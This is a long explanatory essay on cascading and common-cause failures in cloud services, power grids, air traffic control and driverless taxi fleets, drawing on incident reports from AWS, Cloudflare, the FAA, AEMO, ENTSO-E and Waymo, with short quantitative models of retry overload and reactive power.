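AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of them came into conflict. A process called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another process, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Amazon ran them independently in separate locations, so that the system would survive the loss of one. That night, events happened in an unlucky order:

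1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its own, which was now very old.
4. The fast Enactor, which was clearing away very old plans, deleted the one that had just come into force.

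The deletion left the main record with no addresses. It also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair it manually.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. No machine had to break for it to happen. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor relied on it, like an old measurement used by a water tank controller. Amazon ran several Enactors for reliability, yet a conflict between two of them erased the record, which fits Perrow's argument that safety measures can themselves cause accidents.

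Amazon's engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued for nearly twelve more hours.

Much of the disruption came from the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. This system has to check in with each server every few minutes to keep what Amazon calls a lease, and nobody can start a new virtual computer on a server without one. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly expired during the outage. Virtual computers that were already running kept working.

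When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the servers' leases across the whole region. There were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

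By then, a backlog of network settings had built up. New virtual computers started before their network connections worked, so automatic health checks on the machines that distribute traffic kept alternating between failure and success. Each failure took equipment out of service, even when it was healthy, and the next success put it back. This switching overloaded the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Connection errors ended after engineers turned the failover off at 9:36.

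The failure also reached some customers outside Virginia, although regions are meant to keep failures from spreading. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region couldn't run queries on Redshift, another Amazon database, if they signed in with a common type of account. A defect made the software look up their details in Virginia.

### When the overload keeps itself going

Amazon's trouble with the leases closely fits a pattern that *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls metastable failure. Something pushes a system into overload, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the original cause has gone. This behaviour is often the retry, in which a program that gets no answer sends its request again.

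Retries are useful on an ordinary day. If 1% of requests fail independently, a program that tries up to three times will fail on all three only once in a million times.

During an overload, they do the opposite. Suppose a service can handle C = 1,000 requests a second and users' programs send L = 600 new ones a second. If a program gets no answer within a few seconds, it abandons the request and sends it again, up to r = 2 more times. Normally the service answers every request immediately, so the load is just the 600 new requests a second.

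Now suppose a fault blocks the service for a minute and a long queue builds up. When the fault is gone, the service starts on requests whose senders have already given up, so its answers arrive too late to be useful. Every program then uses all its attempts:

load = L(1 + r) = 600 × 3 = 1,800 requests a second

The service can handle only 1,000 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing. The number of people using it has not changed, and nothing is broken any more, but it can't recover by itself until new requests fall below C/(1 + r), or about 333 a second. Between 333 and 1,000 new requests a second, the service works normally until something disturbs it, a state Bronson and colleagues call vulnerable.

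Real services are usually less extreme, since some requests get through. But the example shows why repairing the original fault may not be enough. Operators may also need to turn users away, stop the retries or empty the queue, which restarting machines can do. Amazon's engineers limited incoming work and emptied the queue by restarting the management machines.

Bronson and colleagues based their examples on failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering and health care already knew about similar problems. That seems fair, since the kind of failure the paper describes is a feedback loop that amplifies a disturbance. The name is still useful because it directs engineers' attention to what sustains a failure as well as what started it.

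*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines how common such failures are, using public incident reports from organisations of many sizes. Huang's slides on the work (2022) report 21 metastable failures among more than 600 reports. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries helped to sustain more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, helped trigger about 45% of them.

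Twenty-one in 600 is under 4%, but this is a poor guide to how often metastable failures happen, because companies don't publish reports on most incidents, and the reports they do publish may not contain enough detail to recognise one. Metastable failures are also hard to predict. Bronson and colleagues left open how to build systems that can withstand new kinds of metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) has since shown how an engineer can model a service and predict the conditions that make it vulnerable, though its example was a simple one.

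### Cloudflare's oversized file

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which sells the protection against botnets described earlier, had its worst outage since 2019. Its machines sit between websites and their visitors, so when they fail, people can't reach a site even if the site is working. The outage affected thousands of sites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider (2025).

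One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automatic program. The model reads a file listing the traits of a request, called features, that it should consider. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file, which Cloudflare sent to its entire network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

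At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on the database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that listed the model's features had never specified which part of the database to read, because it previously had access to only one. With access to another, it listed many features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed because it had no other way to handle the error. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the number of features.

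The engineers had trouble working out what was happening because the network kept recovering. They were introducing the new permissions gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had them. Every five minutes, the whole network could receive a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Some staff suspected an attack, perhaps by the Aisuru botnet.

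Cloudflare had made the database change in stages, but it sent the resulting file everywhere at once. Staging the change therefore did little to limit the damage, and it made the cause harder to find.

Errors began at 11:28. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and by 14:30 had replaced the bad one with an older version, which restored most traffic. Many people then tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel and retried when they couldn't, which overloaded it for another 50 minutes. Adding capacity solved the problem. This looks like a small version of the overload that retries can cause, although Cloudflare did not call it a metastable failure.

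The outage also shows that varied software doesn't always prevent shared failures. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the bad file affected both. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block likely bots also blocked real visitors. The old version did less damage, so variety helped somewhat, but much less than one might hope.

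The file belonged to a machine-learning system, but a database query and a fixed memory limit caused the outage, not a bad decision by the model. Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare treated a frequently changing data file as safer than a change to its code, and it had good security reasons for sending the file out quickly. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

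### The ground stop of November 2026

A network failure on Friday 13 November 2026 stopped departures at airports across the United States for more than four hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA said the stop did not cause all of them. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days after the CrowdStrike crash, but that crash affected far more industries and countries than the November failure did.

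The FAA's communications failure began while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a radio site in Arkansas, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Delta CEO Ed Bastian believes 'human error' and faulty equipment*. A router at a radar site in Texas then began to flood the FAA's network with data, and communications became unstable at 17 control centres. Engineers took hours to find the routers, and service returned once these were offline. Richardson (2026) reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that the FAA then stopped installing new routers.

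Officials at first considered a user's mistake, a bad installation and a faulty router as possible causes, and the FAA's head said there was no evidence of an attack or of any involvement by AI. According to *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), from the news digest AiSeek, the explanation by 1 December was that two router models were incompatible. If this second-hand account is right, each router might have worked well enough without the other.

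The stop complicates the argument by Leveson and colleagues that air traffic control is safe because its designers coupled it loosely. The control centres shared a network, so a flood of data could disrupt most of them at once. The system was still loosely coupled in part, because aircraft that had not taken off could wait on the ground while engineers looked for the fault. Bastian estimated that the waiting cost billions of dollars, though he said he knew only what the press had reported about the failure.

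## Have embedded controllers brought down power grids?

Power grids are the closest real test of Vinge's fear. When the FAA's network failed, aircraft that had not taken off could wait on the ground, but a grid has almost no such slack, because power stations have to produce about as much electricity as customers use at every moment. Automatic devices make most of the fast corrections, and many now contain embedded processors that can start or stop a physical machine within a fraction of a second.

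Embedded controllers contributed to the blackouts in South Australia in 2016 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Few of the devices had broken down. Their settings protected individual machines but harmed the grid when many machines followed similar ones at the same time.

### Why machines leave the grid

The current in a power grid goes through about 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. This frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), is almost the same across a connected grid. It falls when customers use more power than power stations produce, because the generators slow down, and it rises when customers use less. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place. A short circuit makes it dip nearby, while long power lines that carry little current tend to push it up. Large changes in frequency or voltage can damage equipment, so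 generators, transformers and big customers have protective devices that disconnect them when a reading leaves a set range. Engineers say that a machine "rides through" a disturbance if it stays connected.

Disconnecting protects the machine but removes its supply or demand from the grid. This can push the frequency or voltage further from normal for every machine still connected, and machines with similar settings may reach their limits at almost the same time.

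Automatic devices could bring down power grids before they ran software. In November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected a power line because engineers had not raised the relay's limit as the line's normal load grew. Other lines then overloaded, and about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States lost power. Embedded processors have since made it cheap to put more elaborate rules into far more machines, and grid operators don't always know what those rules are.

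### South Australia counts to its limit

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, tornadoes with winds of up to 260 kilometres per hour struck South Australia. They damaged three high-voltage lines, and the resulting short circuits sent six voltage shocks through the state's grid in two minutes, according to a minister's summary in the state parliament's record (South Australian Hansard, 2017).

The wind farms kept running through the first shocks, but many turbines could tolerate only a limited number in a short period, and their control systems kept count. Turbines that reached the limit cut their output and kept it low. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes the official inquiry by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, as saying that nine wind farms reduced their output by a total of 456 megawatts (MW). An earlier summary in South Australian Hansard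 (2016) put the number of wind farms then operating at 13.

This took less than seven seconds. Replacement power immediately flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria, but it was more than the connecting line could safely carry, and the line's protection system disconnected the line less than a second later. South Australia's remaining power stations couldn't meet the demand, and the whole state lost power.

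The first stage was a common-cause failure, because the turbines all counted the same voltage shocks and did not pass the failure to each other. It became a cascade when the loss of the wind farms overloaded the line to Victoria, and losing that line left the state with too little power.

AEMO's modelling indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not cut their output, according to ABC's *AEMO releases final report into SA blackout*. AEMO couldn't rule out that later events would have caused a blackout anyway, but knew of no damage that would have done so. It found that the natural variability of wind had not been a material factor.

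AEMO had not expected the limit to operate as it did. AGL, which had wind farms in the state, replied that they had complied with their design, performance standards and licences, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. A wind farm could evidently meet every requirement and still have a setting that endangered the grid. The setting was easy to change, and within weeks AEMO reported that several wind farms had already raised their limits.

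### Trains that needed a technician

On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's power grid recovered quickly from a disturbance, but some of the machines that used its power took longer. Lightning struck a transmission line at 4:52 p.m. Two large generators, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station, then failed to stay fully connected, and the grid also lost smaller local generators, according to *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator.

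Together, these losses exceeded the reserve the grid operator had arranged. The frequency fell until an automatic system cut off 1.1 million customers to keep power on for the rest, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th*. TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* reports that restoring supply took about 40 minutes.

Two types of Siemens electric train had software that shut down their power equipment if the frequency dropped too low. The rail regulator, ORR, found that the software acted within 200 milliseconds of the frequency reaching 49.0 Hz. Seven of the 29 locked trains restarted after their drivers reset them, but 22 needed a technician. Two trains of another type got stuck behind them.

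The tracks still had power almost everywhere, but the technicians had to take a laptop to each locked train. Meanwhile, the locked trains blocked important routes, and railway staff evacuated passengers from 30 trains. The Register (2020) reported that operators cancelled 371 trains entirely and 220 in part, and that another 873 ran late. As with the CrowdStrike crash, the repair was much slower than the failure because each machine needed a visit.

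Siemens accepted that a temporary dip in frequency should not cause a permanent lock-out. A software update had also removed the driver's ability to clear such a lock-out by resetting the battery. ORR thought the people who set the protection had given little weight to the disruption a lock-out would cause, because frequency dips of this size are unusual.

The same operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, also ran other types of train, and none of them shut down, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*. This is good evidence that the trains stopped because of their shared software and not the frequency dip alone. It is also a small example of the protection Vinge expected from varied software, although the mixed fleet didn't help passengers much once the locked trains had blocked the line.

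### When data centres unplug themselves

Large customers can disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running when the grid supply falters, and automatic controls switch to this backup power. The switch protects the data centre but suddenly leaves the grid with surplus electricity.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it. Reconnecting is often sensible because many faults clear by themselves, but this one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. According to Power Magazine, there were six short circuits, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. The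 local voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

The grid's own protection worked correctly every time, but about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Grid operators had not anticipated this, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids. Bauer's slides, *Data Center Event* (2025), report that the data centres were connected at about 60 points, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW.

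Some of the data centres' controls counted the dips, as the Australian turbines had. If too many occurred within a set time, the controls switched the computers to backup power and kept them there until someone switched them back. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. This kind of rule had now surprised grid operators twice in eight years.

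No cascade followed. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and settled in four minutes. The voltage reached 7% above normal before operators switched off equipment that was raising it, and they also reduced the output of power stations. They had time to act partly because Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but Modern Power Systems reports that the grid had no history of losing so much demand at once.

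It has happened at least twice since. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reported that roughly 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together in February 2025, when a power line malfunctioned. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reported that about 3,800 MW of load left the grid on 22 July 2026 after another line fault. This was the largest such event ever for PJM, the region's grid operator, and two and a half times as large as the one in 2024.

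The 2026 event may also have involved a feedback loop. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 MW of demand, and the voltage rose because the lines were carrying less power. The American Public Power Association reports that this high voltage triggered a further response, which may account for most of the remaining 830 MW. None of the three events seems to have caused a wider blackout. But a chain in which each disconnection makes the next more likely is much more worrying than one group of customers disconnecting together. Such a chain had already brought down a grid in Europe.

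### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts under European law to investigate. When it announced the panel's final report in March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the blackout to many interacting factors that led to fast voltage increases and "cascading generation disconnections".

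Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Supplying more of it raises the voltage, and absorbing more of it lowers the voltage. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. If P is the power produced in megawatts and Q the reactive power absorbed in megavars, then

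Q = P × tan φ

The plant's power factor equals cos φ, so it fixes the angle φ. For a power factor of 0.98, Q is about 0.2P, so a plant producing 500 MW would absorb about 100 megavars. If it halved its output, it would absorb only about 50, even if the voltage was already too high, and if it disconnected, it would absorb none.

In the dangerous loop, rising voltage made plants disconnect. This removed some of the absorption of reactive power that was holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

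The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Between 12:03 and 12:22, operators in Spain and France calmed two episodes by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the most detailed sequence of what followed:

| Time | Event |
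|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Several regions lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
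| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The second major disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the last link was lost 8 seconds later. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but people had to switch them on by hand. Some had been switched off a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations were making the voltage dip. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's media briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and there was no time to connect the rest.

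Both countries had automatic systems that cut off customers in an emergency. Engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, when the frequency falls. They worked as designed, but the problem here was high voltage, which cutting off customers can make worse because it leaves the lines even more lightly loaded. Spain had lost roughly 2,500 MW when it began to fall out of step. The grid should have survived that loss as measured against its reserve, because Continental Europe keeps enough to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

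### How close the limits were

Settings in many machines left almost no room for error. Most of continental Europe runs its highest-voltage lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore reach the voltage at which some generators were allowed to disconnect while still being within its permitted range.

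Some plants disconnected even earlier. The panel found plants with voltage limits below those in the rules, and others that disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for the high voltage to pass. Some conventional power stations also seemed to be using their manufacturers' default settings for voltage control, which did not make full use of what the plants could do.

Household equipment probably contributed too. Every rooftop solar system has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid and is controlled by an embedded processor. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that systems disconnected as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. In the minute before the first big loss, net demand on local networks increased by about 317 MW. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that this could have been small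 solar systems switching off, a real increase in demand, or both. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems.

Gaps in the data also prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections, according to pv magazine, so nobody can say exactly how much generation was lost because of correct settings, wrong settings or something else. Similar disconnection limits can explain why many plants disconnected within seconds of each other.

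The official system for classifying grid incidents was not designed for anything so fast either. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. It would have had to stay that high for more than 30 seconds to count as a voltage violation, but the grid had stopped working by then.

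Once the disconnections began, operators had only seconds to act, too little time to stop the collapse. But the danger had built up slowly, and operators had hours beforehand to notice that something was wrong. The voltage had begun to vary significantly by 10:30 a.m. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes persistent high voltage in previous years and more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Similarly, in the flash crash, buyers had been disappearing all afternoon before prices collapsed.

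More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Rail services, traffic lights and telecommunications failed across much of the peninsula. Voice communications at power stations and local network companies also failed, which slowed the recovery. The power and communications networks depended on each other, as in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, but here that dependence prolonged the blackout rather than causing it. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the procedure and that some of the power stations meant to restart the grid were unavailable.

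### Who was to blame

The accounts agree about much of the physical process. They differ mostly over who should have kept the voltage under control.

The Spanish government reported first, in June 2025. It found many causes and ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The government criticized errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

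Red Eléctrica's report emphasised the conventional plants. The company had engaged some of them to control the voltage, and those appear to have underperformed. EPRI's review, which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, best shows the power companies' side. It describes a systemic problem with voltage control, and notes that the number of large conventional generators scheduled to help control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI says that it does not assign blame, but its emphasis suits its sponsors.

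Both criticisms can be true. The ENTSO-E panel found that several large conventional generators had often failed to provide the expected reactive power, but also that the rules set no clear standard for how fast they should respond and no financial penalty for falling short. The panel's job was to find technical causes, and it left liability to the national authorities.

The case for blaming renewable energy is weaker. Wind and solar plants did make the voltage harder to control, but only because Spanish rules required them to keep to the fixed proportion. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the plants could have helped control the voltage, and that Red Eléctrica had requested a rule change and was awaiting approval. Spain made the change on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, according to pv Europe. The panel's simulations also showed that even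 many more heavy spinning generators, which resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. This counts against the theory that Spain had too few of them.

In April 2026, the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and over 19 plants belonging to large energy companies (Ara, *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*). It said that the breaches did not by themselves show who had caused the blackout (quoted in Diari Catalunya, *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*). By October it had about fifty cases, which it expected to close in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). On 3 December, Qué! reported that the first fines the CNMC was preparing were for minor breaches and could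 not exceed €600,000 each (*La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026).

### Could hijacked air conditioners do the same?

Nobody attacked the grid in any of these cases. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes how somebody could, using a botnet of heaters, air conditioners and other high-power appliances. The attacker would not need to break into the grid's control systems, which are better protected than household appliances. Switching enough appliances on or off together could change demand faster than power stations could respond.

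In one simulation, a 1% increase in demand on the Polish grid set off a cascade of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. It would take an estimated 210,000 air conditioners to raise demand that much.

In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) reached a much less alarming conclusion. They simulated attacks on a large North American grid with more of the protections that real grids have, such as automatically disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls. Most of the attacks caused limited power cuts or split the grid into parts, but did not black out the whole system.

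The two differ most in what happens after the first overload. In a model without emergency protection, the power shortage grows until generators disconnect, whereas in a model with it, the grid cuts off some customers early to keep supplying the rest. The results also depend on how much spare capacity the lines have before the attack. Operators normally run a grid so that it can lose any one major component and keep working, and that margin also absorbs a sudden rise in demand. A grid already close to its limits could fail after a much smaller attack.

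The real events provide a rough check on both. Dark Reading's *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated* gives a range of 1.5 to 5 kilowatts for heaters and air conditioners. If each hijacked appliance uses 3 kilowatts, the 3,800 MW that left the grid in Virginia in 2026 equals nearly 1.3 million appliances switching off together, and the grid apparently coped. The 456 MW that the wind farms lost in South Australia equals only about 150,000 appliances switching on, but the state was much smaller, and a storm had just damaged its lines.

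Huang and colleagues seem closer to the truth about large grids in good condition. But their conclusion depends on protection systems acting as the model assumes, and a simulation is unlikely to reveal a setting that its developers don't know about. In South Australia, protective settings in the wind farms helped cause the blackout, and in Spain the emergency system was designed for a different problem.

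An attacker would also have to take over devices that use a lot of power. The largest recent botnets consist mostly of devices such as television boxes, which use a few watts each, so switching on millions of them would barely affect a grid. A home car charger, by contrast, often draws about 7 kilowatts, so around 140,000 of them could add a gigawatt of demand if they all started together with cars plugged in. A battery that feeds the grid can cause an even larger swing for its size, because it can switch from supplying power to drawing it.

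Solar inverters may be the more immediate concern, since many connect to their manufacturers' servers. In March 2025, the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from three large manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. It estimated that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 gigawatts of solar power, less than 2% of Europe's capacity, to lower the grid's frequency to 49 Hz, at which point operators have to cut off customers. Forescout sells security products, and its estimate assumes that the attacker can switch off all of that capacity at once while the sun is shining.

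The closest thing to a real test came on 29 December 2025, when attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, some of which still had factory passwords on their equipment. The attackers damaged the devices that let grid operators communicate with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity, according to Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska.

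## Has AI inside infrastructure already caused such failures?

The turbines, trains and data centres that disturbed power grids all seem to have followed fixed rules that engineers wrote. An AI model learns much of its behaviour from data, so even its developers may not know what it will do in an unusual situation. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a large infrastructure cascade to a decision by such a model. In the two closest cases, large numbers of cars in a driverless taxi fleet stopped, first in San Francisco in December 2025 and then in Wuhan in March 2026. In both, the driving software seems to have been less at fault than the arrangements around it.

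### Mostly advice, with some exceptions

Official guidance gives a fairly clear picture of how industrial plants use AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of three American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of six allied countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water treatment works. The guidance goes through such a system level by level, from the sensors and motors up to the company's offices:

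| Level | Typical use of AI | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and motors | They supply data for models | Nobody at this level |
| Local controllers | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | Sometimes the controller itself |
| Control of one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble | Operators, after an alert |
| Control of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and make recommendations | Staff |
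| Company offices | Language models and AI agents analyse data and help with business processes | Varies, but usually away from the machinery |

The last column is an interpretation. The guidance lists potential uses along with established ones, and includes no figures on how many plants use AI in these ways. But it suggests that AI near the machinery is mostly small predictive models, and that people usually decide what to do with the predictions.

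For now, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anybody notices them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also warn that AI could tie actions together more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure, which is close to Perrow's point about coupling.

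Some AI models already control equipment on their own. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. The system sent new instructions every few minutes, a local controller checked them against safety limits, and staff could take over. In early 2022, AI software from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days.

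Grid operators mainly use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. People or conventional software then act on the forecasts. According to CISA's guidance, manufacturers have also begun to equip operators' devices with models that predict changes in grid frequency. Battery operators automate more of their decisions. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, automatically buys and sells electricity for large batteries.

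It is harder to tell how much telephone networks depend on AI. The trade group TM Forum has a scale for their automation, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), but the grade doesn't show whether a learned model or a fixed rule makes the changes. In cloud computing, the same AI agent (a model that takes actions through software with little or no human approval of each step) may only suggest a command, run it after an engineer approves it, or run it without approval, depending on how the engineer has set it up.

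Driverless taxis are the most visible exception. Their software steers and brakes without human approval, although it can contact remote staff for help in difficult situations.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

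Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks as a precaution early on, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Waymo started recalling some cars at around 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a response. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to its depots. The company doesn't explain the sharp rise in requests, but the sunset at about that time or the already congested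 streets could have contributed.

Waymo has not published how many requests it receives or how many people answer them, but invented numbers can show how the delay could appear so suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. About 13 requests arrive each minute, so cars rarely have to wait.

Now suppose that dark signals make each car ask every 20 minutes. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 200 cars are waiting and 600 are driving:

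requests = 600 / 20 = 30 a minute

wait = 200 / 30 = 6.7 minutes

Each car asks only three times as often as before, but the typical wait goes from almost nothing to nearly seven minutes.

This overload is milder than the one that retries cause in cloud services, but a waiting robotaxi, unlike a waiting program, can block a road. A post from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car in isolation.

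Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with somebody retrieving the car. The total overstates how many stops the problem with confirmations caused, because it includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic. Waymo also reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

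The city and Waymo describe the effect on emergency services differently. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The head of the city's emergency department complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Both accounts can be true, because Waymo's count wouldn't include a fire truck that waited for a Waymo to move.

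Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's figures seem to support this. The cars generally recognised the dark signals, but the company had set a rule that required more staff than it had available. Better driving software might have needed fewer confirmations, but asking for help is not the same as making a bad decision. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. This may have slowed remote help, though Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

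The power cut was a common cause, since hundreds of cars running the same software met the same problem on the same afternoon. They also shared one team of remote workers, so a delay for one car could delay them all.

Waymo has made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area for its cars as having a power cut, so that they request fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it also gives the driving software more responsibility. If somebody marked an area wrongly, every Waymo there would receive the same wrong information.

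### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was probably more dangerous, and its cause is much less clear. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

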